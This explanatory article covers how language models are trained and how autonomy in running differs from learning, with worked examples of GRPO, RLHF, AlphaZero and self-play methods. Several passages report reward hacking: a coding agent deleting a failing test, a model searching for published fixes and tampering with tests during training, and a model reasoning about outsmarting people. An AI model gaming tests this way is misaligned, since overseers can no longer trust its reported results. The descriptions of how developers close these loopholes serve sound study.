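# Human-driven training and autonomous operation in AI systems

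## Training, deployment and the three questions behind the distinction

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be trained by humans and also act on its own, because autonomy describes how a system runs, not how it was made. People often sort AI systems into those that humans have to train, where a spam filter seems to belong, and those that act on their own, where a self-driving car seems to belong. But a spam filter that learned from messages people had marked as spam goes through millions of messages with nobody looking, and a self-driving car's software was also trained on driving data that people collected. Similarly, an AI agent that writes software goes through a long training process that people set up, and it may then work for hours without them.

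### Models, weights and inference

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as a passage of text, and returns an output, such as the text likely to come next. Most current models are neural networks, which pass the input through many layers of simple arithmetic. The result depends on a long list of numbers called weights. In symbols, y = f(x, w), where x is the input, w the weights and y the output. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a family of six language models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion weights, though the largest model uses only 23 billion of them for any one token (a word or a piece of a word).

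Engineers write the code that computes f, and training finds the values of w. The basic step is that when the model makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections in the network so that the model does better (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*).

A toy case shows one such adjustment. Take a model with a single weight that multiplies its input, so that y = w × x. With w = 2 and an input of 3, the output is 6. Suppose the right answer, according to the training data, is 9. The model is off by 3, and the squared error is 9. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to the weight, 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18, and the minus sign means that a larger weight would bring the error down. So the algorithm moves the weight a small step against the slope, say a hundredth of its size, from 2 to 2.18. The output is now 6.54 and the squared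 error about 6.05. Training a large model means doing this for billions of weights at once, again and again, over an enormous number of examples. (Later stages of training often put a score in place of the right answer, but the weights still shift towards whatever does better.)

Inference is the use of a trained model. The input varies between requests, but the weights normally stay as training left them. In the toy case, an input of 3 always produces 6.54.

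A language model can answer the same question differently each time, usually because of chance rather than learning. The model computes a probability for each possible next token. The surrounding software then picks one, often partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

Users of one large vendor's models can be fairly sure that the weights stay fixed. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, a documentation page for its Claude models, each model identifier refers to one fixed snapshot. Anthropic does not change the weights behind an existing identifier, and it releases updated versions under new ones. It may change the software that serves the model, including the filters that check for unsafe content and the logic that picks tokens, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour. This is the vendor's own account of its service. Keeping the weights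 fixed is also a choice, since it is mathematically possible to update them while a system is in use.

Deployment puts a trained model to use, whether in a public product or inside the company that built it. It nearly always involves more than the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications.

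### From a model to an agent

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It has no memory between calls and no loop, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). Its output may contain a request to run a program or open a file, but other software has to carry the request out. This software, called the harness, gives the model tools, executes the actions its output calls for, feeds the results back in as new input and determines when to stop. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), a study of coding agents, defines an agent as the model and harness together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the surrounding software "scaffolding", while Hugging Face uses that word for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the code that runs the loop, though it notes that many products use "harness" for everything except the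 model. There is less disagreement about what the harness adds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, singles out one difference between agents and earlier generative models, which is that agents can act and directly affect the systems they connect to.

### One model, two jobs

Suppose a programmer pastes a function into a plain chat window with a Claude model and asks why the function returns the wrong date in leap years. The model explains, and the programmer doubts one point and asks again. The model does nothing between messages, and if its explanation is wrong, no code has changed.

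The same programmer sets up a scheduled task in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and selects the same model for it. The task is to run the project's tests every weeknight, fix any failures and leave the fixes for review. Anthropic runs such tasks on its own servers by default, so they run even when the programmer's laptop is shut. At the scheduled time, the harness copies the project and starts calling the model. *How Claude Code works*, published by Anthropic, lists a typical sequence for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. If a test still fails, the agent repeats the process. By morning, the proposed changes are ready for review. They appear under the programmer's name because the agent works through the programmer's account.

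Nothing here is exotic. The chat service Claude.ai and Claude Code run on the same model, as Matt Pocock notes in a dictionary of AI terms for practitioners, and they behave differently because their harnesses differ. Without tools, as Anthropic explains, Claude can only respond with text. It returns text at night as well. In the afternoon the text went to a screen, where a person read it; at night it goes to a program that treats parts of it as commands. (Most chat products now have some tools of their own, such as web search. The plain kind keeps the contrast clean.)

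### Three questions

Asking whether an AI system "needs human training" or "acts autonomously" combines at least three questions: who or what shaped its behaviour, how much people steer it while it runs, and whether it keeps learning while it runs.

The first question is who or what shaped the system's behaviour. The model's weights are the same in the afternoon and at night, and they came out of a training process that Anthropic's staff set up. The rest of the behaviour comes from what surrounds the model. For the overnight job, the programmer wrote the instructions and chose which code the agent may work on, how much of the internet it can reach and which outside services it may use. So people shaped all of it, directly or indirectly. *What is AI?*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose member countries have agreed on a definition of an AI system,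 states more generally that the development of any AI system always traces back to a human who began it. If that is right, a human origin cannot distinguish one sort of AI system from another.

The two jobs differ in how closely a person steers them. In the chat window, a person decides after every reply whether to continue, whereas an overnight run may take dozens of steps without anyone watching. In the usual setting, Anthropic uses a second model, a classifier, to allow or block actions that would otherwise wait for the user's approval. Some actions still pause the run until a person responds, even overnight, such as those the user has written a rule to stop. A long enough series of blocked actions also pauses it.

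The programmer could also run the same agent, on the same model, at a desk in the daytime. In its manual mode, Claude Code needs approval before every file edit and shell command, and pressing Escape once stops it. That makes three quite different amounts of human steering with the same weights, so the weights alone cannot determine the amount.

The chat and the overnight job also match on learning, because neither changes the weights, even after a month of nightly repairs. Claude Code can save notes to a file and load them at the start of a later session. The notes may well change what it does, but they change the input x, not the weights w. A system that keeps learning in use need not be very independent. The OECD's example is a speech recogniser that adapts to its owner's voice. Its model keeps changing, but if it only writes down what its owner dictates, it takes no steps of its own.

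The answers to the three questions can therefore vary independently. The weights have the same origin in the afternoon and at night, but the steering changes a great deal. A person is present throughout with both the chat window and the speech recogniser, but only one of the two systems is still learning.

### Two mistaken inferences

Mixing up the questions can lead to two errors. One is to conclude that a system cannot act alone because people trained it, perhaps on the assumption that a system that depends on people for its abilities must also depend on them to operate. Much older and simpler software is a counterexample. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, discusses the Kubernetes operator, a program that watches a group of servers and corrects them whenever they drift from the state an engineer has specified. A developer fixes its entire policy,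 meaning its rule for what to do in each situation, before it starts. It then runs with nobody present. Foster would not call it an agent, because people settled its policy beforehand, but allows that it may be autonomous in execution.

The model inside the overnight coding agent is also a fixed function, as Foster points out, yet no one wrote down in advance the steps it will take tonight. These two facts are compatible because each output changes the next input. The model's first output leads the harness to run the tests, and the error message becomes part of the input to the second call. The second call requests a file, which becomes part of the input to the third. By the fortieth call, the input depends on everything that has happened since the first, including bugs nobody knew about, so the agent can take a course of action that its makers never foresaw.

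The inference is partly right, because training largely determines how well a model does long unattended jobs. The developers of *K2-Horizon* built their models with agentic tasks in mind. The mistake is to infer that a model cannot work without people at all.

The opposite error is to assume that a system must be teaching itself because it acts alone. This error is more tempting because an agent at work looks like it is learning. It tries a repair, and when the test fails, it tries a different one that passes. The change is in the text given to the model, which now includes a record of the failed attempt. The lesson is lost in a new session unless someone, or the harness, has saved it.

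The word "agent" makes the distinction between training and operation harder to see. As Hugging Face explains, the term came from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a system makes attempts and receives scores, so acting and learning go together. During training, a harness runs many agent loops in parallel, and a separate program, the trainer, scores the results and uses them to update the weights. An agent that repairs code during training and one that repairs code for a customer could go through the same steps, but a trainer updates the weights only in the first case. Even careful definitions can blur this difference. The OECD rightly lists autonomy and adaptiveness as separate properties, but then explains autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement", which makes learning part of autonomy again.

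The confusion has practical consequences. Suppose the programmer comes in on Tuesday and finds that the agent got the tests to pass by deleting the one that failed. Because its weights are fixed, the agent will not learn better or worse habits by Friday, and given the same instructions and a similar bug, it may well delete a failing test again. Instead of waiting for it to improve, the programmer can forbid the deletion in the instructions, restrict what the agent can access or switch to another model.

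## How a current model is trained and what people contribute

The weights that stay fixed while a coding agent works overnight are produced by a training process with several stages, and few companies describe all of them in detail. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, does so for a model of the same name, which has about a trillion weights and uses 35 billion of them for any one token. The model did not lead the field when it came out, as its developers acknowledge, but its pipeline is fairly typical. IQuest Research's *IQuest-Q1* (2026), which presents an open model from October, describes much the same order of stages.

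People can drive training by supplying the data, setting the objective or deciding how the process runs. They can do some of these without the others. For instance, a company could train a model entirely on text that other models wrote and still choose every objective itself. A person can do all three without setting any weights by hand.

### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Microsoft AI used 30 trillion tokens from web pages, PDFs, books, academic papers and public code. Code made up 54.6% of the total, science and engineering 15.8% and general web text 14.9%. The company added no text written by language models and tried to remove any already in its sources. Language models helped clean some pages, but they could only keep or delete passages.

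The largest human contribution came mostly from people who had no part in the project, such as programmers who had put their code online years earlier.

The objective is simple to state. At each position in a text, the model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that could come next, out of a vocabulary of about 200,000. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all positions:

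L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t and N is the number of tokens. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". If the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the loss at that position is 0.11. At a probability of 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.61, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. Training lowers the average loss through the same kind of small steps as in the toy case with one weight. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

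Microsoft AI based each update on a batch of about 134 million tokens, so 30 trillion tokens works out to about 224,000 updates, each adjusting roughly a trillion weights. Staff set the schedule for the step size beforehand. The loss jumped several times early in the run, mostly on code, but came back down. Nobody skipped data or changed training settings during the run. When hardware failed, software could switch to spare machines and resume from a recent checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Failures and slowdowns took up 51 hours, about a tenth of the run, which implies that pretraining lasted around three weeks.

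The training software is also deterministic, so two runs with the same hardware, software and settings produce bit-for-bit identical weights. People therefore made their whole contribution to this run before it began, apart from keeping the machines going.

Much of that contribution was choosing what to train on. To compare mixes of data, staff first had to decide what the model should be good at. They expressed this judgement as a formula that scores a model on texts it has never seen, with half of the weight on code, 17.5% each on mathematics and on other science and engineering, 10% on general knowledge and 5% on multilingual text. They then trained several thousand small models on different mixes and compared the scores, with software doing most of the searching.

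Results from the small models could also be misleading. For an earlier generation of the model, staff had compared a data mix heavy in science with one heavy in code. The science mix did better on science texts in small models and early in a much larger run, but halfway through that run the code mix overtook it on the same texts. Staff suspected the cause was two science sources with a lot of near-repetition, which may help a small model more than a large one. They began to check how a mix's effect changes with model size before choosing one.

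### Mid-training

After pretraining, Microsoft AI trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, in a stage engineers call mid-training. The objective was still to predict the next token. The data came from the same collection, but staff narrowed it to the better sources and changed the proportions to 55% code, 35% science and mathematics, and 10% everything else. They also increased the amount of text the model could take in at once from about 16,000 tokens to about 262,000, enough for a sizeable software project.

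Leading models now generally include a mid-training stage, according to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), though companies have published little about how they build it. The researchers, at the chip maker NVIDIA, used records of AI agents at work for a tenth of their own mid-training data. They then tested a small NVIDIA model, after later fine-tuning, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. It scored 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training but no agent records, and 63.5% with the records included. The agent records thus produced most of the gain, at least on this test and for this model.

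Microsoft's mid-training data contained no synthetic agent records, and its model had seen no AI-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. At this point the model could continue a text very well, but it had not yet been trained how to behave when someone asks it for help. It might well have continued a question with more questions.

### Reinforcement learning by comparing answers

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. In this pipeline, most of it is reinforcement learning, which trains the model using scores for its own attempts. Microsoft AI used a version of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. A language model's "policy" is the set of probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens.

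Take a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model writes a group of eight answers, which differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. A program compares each final result with the known one and gives a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Say two are right. The mean reward is then 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is about 0.433. The next step is to compute an "advantage" for each answer:

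A = (R − mean) / std

Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the six wrong ones less likely, with a push proportional to A.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer contains nine good steps and one mistake, the good steps become less probable along with the mistake. A lucky guess that turns out to be correct becomes more probable. This method is crude, and it works only because such errors tend to average out over a very large number of attempts.

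The advantage compares an answer with the model's other attempts at the same problem, so the same result can count for more or less depending on how those attempts went. If seven of the eight answers had been right, each of them would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the wrong one would have had −2.65. If all eight had been right, or all eight wrong, every reward would have equalled the mean and the model would have had nothing to learn from.

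For this reason the software filters problems by pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. The model first writes 16 answers to a problem, and the software keeps the problem only if between 5% and 80% of them (one to twelve answers) are right. The model then writes a full group of 128 answers, which the software uses only if between 10% and 80% are right. Because the attempts come from a recent version of the model, the selection changes as the model improves. Problems that were too hard early on can come into use later, and those that become too easy drop out. Staff set the limits, but nobody picks individual problems.

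GRPO also limits how far one group of answers can change the model. The software compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With Microsoft's starting settings, a good answer stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 2.5 times its original value, and a bad answer stops pushing it down once it falls to 0.4 times that value. A control loop raises the upper limit when the model's choices become too uniform and lowers it when they become too random.

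Staff changed the training objective as they saw what it produced. As answers grew longer, the model began to mix foreign words into its English reasoning, which coincided with instability in training. Staff added a reward term that favours reasoning in English. They also added a length penalty, stronger on easy problems than on hard ones, so that the model could still think at length where it needed to. In both cases, people identified an unwanted habit and changed the objective, and the next several thousand updates adjusted the model's behaviour.

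Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts. In the largest of these runs, 4,096 of the 4,864 chips produced answers and 768 updated the model's weights.

### Where the scores come from

Microsoft AI trained three specialist models from the same mid-trained model: one for science, mathematics and contest programming, one for agentic coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety. It used the method above for all three, but the tasks and the source of the scores differed.

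**Science and mathematics.** The company collected more than five million problems from textbooks, academic papers, forums, competitions and commercial suppliers. Language models found the questions and answers in these documents and matched them. During training, a program or an AI judge compares the model's final answer with the reference answer. For contest programming, software runs the model's code against a set of tests.

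Published answers are sometimes wrong, and a wrong reference answer would penalize the model for correct answers. So when a strong model rarely reached the reference answer, a judge compared that answer with the strong model's most common one, shown in random order. If the judge preferred the model's answer, the company discarded the problem. This check could remove a good problem that the models found difficult, but keeping a problem with a wrong reference answer would be worse.

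**Agentic coding.** Each task comes with an environment for the agent to act on, which consists of a sealed-off copy of a software project, a description of a problem and some tests. The company began with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code, from the public site GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that a project had accepted, that changed both code and tests, and that belonged to a reported issue. An AI agent then tried to build a working copy of each project and succeeded for 2.08 million of them.

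The scoring uses work that human programmers had already done. The software runs the project's tests without the programmer's fix and then with it. Tests that fail without the fix and pass with it show whether a solution solves the problem, while those that pass both times show whether it has broken anything else. After further checks, 265,617 environments from 94,044 projects remained. An agent rewrote the original description where it was too vague ("fix things" is a typical example).

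In training, the model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it stops making tool calls or runs out of time, steps or space. The grader then runs the tests, and every token the model produced receives the same resulting advantage.

The model also found ways to pass the tests without solving the problem. It searched the internet for the published fix, looked for it in the project's saved history and tampered with the tests. The agent that deletes a failing test overnight is doing something similar. Training encourages such shortcuts when it rewards passing tests. Staff cut off or restricted internet access, removed the later history from each project and had the grader restore all test files before scoring. A language model checks for further tricks, and people review the runs it flags. Microsoft AI concedes that some tricks are hard to prevent, such as altering the testing software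 itself.

To train the model to use other tools, the company used some environments built by people and generated more than 150 others from short descriptions in plain English. These imitate services such as travel booking or stock control, and include 130,000 tasks. They run on invented databases, so the model can practice actions such as canceling flights without affecting real passengers.

**Helpfulness and safety.** No program can test whether an answer is clear or considerate, so the company had annotators, hired through several outside firms, compare answers side by side and score them from 1 to 5. It then trained a reward model, built from its own base model, to predict these scores. After training on a limited number of human judgements, the reward model can score any number of new answers. During reinforcement learning, this part of an answer's reward is the probability that the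 reward model gives to the top score.

This technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is older than today's chatbots. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to choose between short clips showing simulated robots or video games, fitted a reward model to their choices, and used the model's scores to train a system. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same approach to make the language model GPT-3 follow instructions. People wrote sample answers and ranked the model's own. Microsoft's use of annotators descends from this technique, but human preference is now one of several scores.

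The others include simple checks for requests such as "use fewer than 10 words", and AI judges that follow written guidelines, which staff can change far more quickly than they can collect new human scores. For factual questions, a judge grades answers on whether they are correct and how confident they sound. A confident correct answer scores highest, an admission of ignorance scores lower, and a confident falsehood scores lowest.

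A reward model can be badly wrong about things its annotators were not mainly judging. In one audit, 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy still got a score of 3 or more from the reward model. If the software had only added up the scores, a well-written answer to a dangerous request could have outscored a safe one. Instead, any response that a safety judge marks as a violation gets the lowest possible reward, whatever its other merits. The judge is a model applying a policy that people wrote, so its mistakes also affect the weights of the model being trained.

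### From three specialists to one released model

Microsoft AI used supervised fine-tuning to combine the specialists. This is next-token prediction again, but on example answers instead of general text. The examples came from the three specialists, with 56% from science and coding, 11% from agentic work and 33% from helpfulness and safety. Filters removed defective examples, and AI judges also rated the style of the helpfulness and safety ones. A last, shorter round of reinforcement learning aimed to improve safety and style and to reduce refusals of harmless requests. Staff kept some mathematics and coding in that round because the model's reasoning slowly got worse without it.

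Reinforcement learning needed more attention from people than pretraining had. Early on, some runs collapsed when tiny numerical differences built up between the software that wrote the answers and the software that updated the weights. Going back to a checkpoint from just before the collapse often failed because the weights were already damaged. Staff instead took around a million answers from the run, fine-tuned a mid-trained model on them and restarted from that model. They used the same method to carry progress over to a newer base model. People decided when to stop a run and where to start the next one, while the software still made the updates.

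People also tested the model. Raters from the firm Surge AI compared its answers on 1,276 everyday tasks with those of two Anthropic models. They preferred its answers to Claude Sonnet 4.6's in 49% of cases and Sonnet's in 45%. Against the stronger Claude Opus 4.6, they preferred its answers in 43% of cases and Opus's in 52%. Red teamers, who try to provoke bad behaviour, worked through more than 2,170 scenarios during training. They kept finding the same weak points, such as harmful requests disguised as fiction, and staff turned these into new training data. In the priority categories, the attacks' success rate fell by about 22%. Such tests inform a release, but someone in the company has to decide that the results are good enough.

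### A pipeline with more machine-made material

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), also from June, describes a model with 550 billion weights, trained with a rather different balance of human and machine work. Its 20 trillion tokens of pretraining data include a lot of synthetic text. For one dataset, a language model wrote quiz questions based on encyclopedia articles. For others, models wrote new questions in the style of public test collections, leaving out the parts that researchers reserve for testing.

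Nemotron went through fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, and other developers' models wrote much of the fine-tuning material. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 acted as the agent in about 370,000 command-line sessions. In a single reinforcement learning run, Nemotron then made 16 attempts at each prompt across a wide range of environments, including office work, web search, coding and safety.

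With so many subjects in one run, each gets only a small share of every update. NVIDIA therefore also trained more than ten specialist teachers and merged their abilities into one student. Microsoft's combined model learned from answers that the specialists had written. In NVIDIA's method the student writes the answer, and the teacher for that subject scores every token in it:

A = log p(teacher) − log p(student)

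If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is +1.10 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher would have given it 0.05, the score is −1.39 and the token becomes less likely. This method can mark one bad step among nine good ones, whereas a GRPO reward reflects only how the whole answer turned out.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, the student's score rose from 44.5% to 54.0% over two rounds, passing its teacher's 50.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the student's score rose only from 25.6% to 26.7%, while the teacher scored 32.1%. NVIDIA suggests this is because the teacher can only score what the student writes, so it has little to reward if the student rarely produces the reasoning a problem needs.

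Even with machine-written data, staff had to intervene twice when pretraining broke down. After about 8 trillion tokens the loss began to climb, and they traced the problem to a less precise way of adding up the adjustments, which they had adopted to save time. They went back to an earlier checkpoint and undid that change. The loss climbed again at about 16 trillion tokens, and they never found the cause. They returned to the checkpoint at 15 trillion, began shrinking the step size early and cut the planned length of the run to 20 trillion tokens.

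Microsoft's pretraining used human text and ran without intervention, while NVIDIA's used more machine-written text and needed people to step in. The amount of human material in a model is a poor guide to how closely people managed its training. At both companies, staff chose the objectives, including which models would act as teachers and judges.

### What closed laboratories disclose

Both of these reports run to dozens of pages on training, but the companies behind the most widely used models publish much less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes training in general terms in a few sentences. The data came from the public internet, from partner companies and from users, human trainers and researchers. Reinforcement learning taught the model to reason before it answers. The card also gives a few details on particular behaviours. For example, OpenAI trained its agents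 to undo their own changes to files while leaving a simulated user's work alone.

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers model development in three sentences. They name pretraining, mid-training and then a mixture of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals". Elsewhere the company explains that an AI judge rates how serious a piece of bad behaviour is and lowers the reward to match. It released the model on its own assessment that, with safeguards, Grok 4.20 posed no significantly greater risk than earlier versions. For Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with the same weights, Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data.

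All this fits the pattern of the open reports, and it would be surprising if these models were trained in a wholly different way. But OpenAI and xAI do not say how much their models learned from human ratings and how much from AI judges. A phrase like "human and synthetic" could describe a model that learned almost entirely from either one.

### What people do and what runs without them

An algorithm computes the individual weight updates in every stage that Microsoft and NVIDIA describe. People could not do this by hand, because there are hundreds of thousands of updates to a trillion weights, and without the algorithm nobody would know which way to move a given weight. People affect the weights by supplying the material, objectives and tests, and they decide whether to release the resulting model. The table shows these contributions for Microsoft AI's pipeline.

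| Stage | What people do | What runs without them |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Write the original text and code; choose sources and filters; decide how much each subject matters | Programs and language models extract text, sort it and remove duplicates |
| Pretraining | Set the objective, batch size and schedule; keep the machines running | Software computes the loss and makes about 224,000 updates |
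| Mid-training | Choose a narrower mix and longer texts | Software continues the updates over 3.55 trillion more tokens |
| Science and mathematics specialist | Write the original problems and answers; set the reward formula and pass-rate limits | The model writes answers; programs and AI judges score them; software drops problems that are too easy or too hard |
| Agentic coding specialist | Fix the original bugs and write the tests; close loopholes; review suspicious runs | AI agents build environments; the model attempts the tasks; automated tests and AI judges score the results |
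| Helpfulness and safety specialist | Score sample answers; write the safety policy and style guide | A reward model, AI judges and simple checks score new answers |
| Merging and final round | Choose the proportions of examples; decide which faults still need work | Software filters the examples, fine-tunes the model and runs the last round of reinforcement learning |
| Testing and release | Compare answers; try to provoke failures; decide whether to release | Programs run benchmarks and automated attacks |

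## How far training can proceed without people

The training pipelines at Microsoft and NVIDIA depend on people for data, an objective and decisions about how to run the process. The companies' practice does not show how much of this human input is necessary. Researchers have tried to do without it in each of these areas, and have got much further in some than in others.

### Learning a game from its rules

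The clearest success of training without people is AlphaZero, which David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind presented in December 2017. The program learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi without seeing any human games. It started with only the rules and a neural network with random weights.

For any position, the network gives a probability p to each legal move and predicts the result with a number v between −1 and +1. Before each move, the program simulates 800 continuations, using p and v to decide which lines to explore, and counts how often it tried each move. These counts, converted to shares π, are normally a better guide than the network's first guess. The program plays a whole game against itself in this way until the rules produce a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

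loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The squared term pulls the predicted result towards the real one, and the sum over the legal moves pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves the search ranked highest. A better network improves the next search, which then gives the network better targets.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the rest. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game match that DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

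AlphaZero trained without any human games, but people still set its objective, which was to win games that people had invented, and DeepMind's staff designed the network, the search and the training schedule. Chess also has rules that a computer can apply perfectly, using very little computation to determine who won each game. Few subjects have rules like this, and none exist for judging whether an explanation is clear or a reply is considerate.

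### Language models without human answers

Mathematics and programming come closest to chess, because software can often check an answer. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used such checks to train the model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Developers usually fine-tuned a model on worked solutions before starting reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that step and applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model. It rewarded the model for correct answers, working code and putting its reasoning between the right markers, but not for reasoning in any particular way.

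On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. During training, the model wrote longer answers and increasingly went back to check its steps. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so the company began training the released model, DeepSeek-R1, by fine-tuning it on several thousand readable examples.

R1-Zero's last stage of training used no human demonstrations of reasoning, but it still needed problems with known answers and a model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek's base model already produced some of the celebrated self-checking before any reinforcement learning. Some of the behavior that seemed new was probably learned from text during pretraining and then strengthened by reinforcement learning.

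*Absolute Zero* (2025) also removes the need for people to supply problems. A single model both invents tasks and solves them. Each task involves a short program, an input and the resulting output, one of which is hidden. The model must predict the output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write the program from several input-output pairs and a short description.

The model invents a task of either of the first two kinds by looking at a few earlier tasks and writing a new program with an input. Software runs the program and rejects it if it has a syntax error, uses unsafe functions or gives different outputs on different runs. Otherwise the software records the output and adds the task to a store. For the third kind, the model takes a program from the store and writes new inputs and a description. The model then attempts the tasks, and software checks its answers by running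 code.

The inventor's reward depends on the solver's average success rate s:

R = 1 − s if s is above 0, and R = 0 if s is 0

If the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, the inventor receives a reward of 0.75. If it succeeds every time, or never, the inventor receives nothing. The formula therefore favours tasks that the model can only just solve, so the tasks get harder as the model improves. Training a 7-billion-weight coding model this way raised its average score on coding tests from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics tests from 23.9% to 39.1%, although nobody had given it a mathematics problem in this stage. The "zero" refers only to the tasks, since the algorithm also begins with a pretrained model.

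Later work applies the same idea beyond small puzzles. In December 2025, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta had a model plant bugs in real software projects and then learn to repair them, without human bug reports or human-written tests. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real bugs, rose by 10.4 percentage points. *Dr. Zero*, from January 2026, applies the method to web-search agents. One copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them. Both projects need raw material from people, working code for the first and searchable documents for the second.

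*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly how much the source of the tasks matters. The researchers compared 95 ways of producing tasks for coding and command-line agents. For each, they had a language model attempt 10,000 tasks, then fine-tuned a small model on the records of those attempts. The resulting models scored from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Machine-made bugs in software projects ranked first overall, followed by questions people asked on two technical help forums. Having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder or add constraints did not reliably help.

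Every demonstration in that experiment came from a model. Raoof and colleagues trained a larger model on 100,000 such demonstrations, and it averaged 44.8% on seven agent tests, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model with open training data. At least in software, people no longer have to show an agent how to do a task, but the things people have wanted to do with computers are still among the best sources of tasks.

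### The objection from model collapse

According to a well-known argument, none of this can last, because errors should build up and variety should disappear when models learn from the output of other models. For example, suppose one text in 1,000 mentions some rare subject, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 new texts. The chance that none of them mentions the subject is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those texts never encounters the subject, and neither does any model after it.

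Common material also becomes less varied, but more slowly. For example, if you draw N points from a bell curve, fit a new curve to them by the standard method and repeat, each round multiplies the variance, a measure of spread, by (1 − 1/N) on average. With 100 points per round, about 13% of the original variance remains after 200 rounds.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues named the effect model collapse and demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. They fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, fine-tuned the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in every generation, the models got only slightly worse.

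Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues made this the basis of their reply the same year. They argued that the collapse experiments throw away the old data each time, whereas in practice new synthetic text joins the human text already there. For linear regression, a simple model that mathematicians can analyse exactly, they compared the two cases. Let E be the error after the first round. If each round replaces the data, the error after n rounds is n × E, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, it is at most

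E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

and this sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Their experiments with small language models and image models pointed the same way.

Even when error stays bounded, extra training data can be wasted. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) showed, also in a simplified setting, that even a small fixed share of poor synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. Larger experiments are more encouraging. Feiyang Kang and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 language models on different mixes of data. At large data budgets, a mix of one-third model-rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than ordinary web text alone. Rephrased text alone brought no such gain, and model-written textbook-style text alone did worse on many subjects. Pretraining therefore still relies mainly on human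 text, but models can help people get more out of it.

The objection is weaker still where something outside the model checks its work. In Shumailov's chain, each model's output went straight into the next with no check on whether it was true. An agent's command either works or fails, and the result contains information that the model did not have. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Orchard*, trained a web-browsing agent with 4 billion weights on about 400 demonstrations from a model with 235 billion, then let it practise on 2,200 tasks. The smaller model ended up well ahead of the larger one, which it could not have done by copying alone. The result depends on having a place to practise and some way to score the attempts, which again raises the question of who decides what counts as success.

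### Who sets the objective

In *Absolute Zero*, the model picks its own tasks but not its own goals. People wrote the reward formula, chose programs as the subject and decided that running a program determines whether an answer is correct. The model cannot change any of this. When the researchers trained a Llama model this way, it once produced reasoning about outsmarting other machines and people, though nobody had asked for it. The reward does nothing to discourage such reasoning because it depends only on the final answer.

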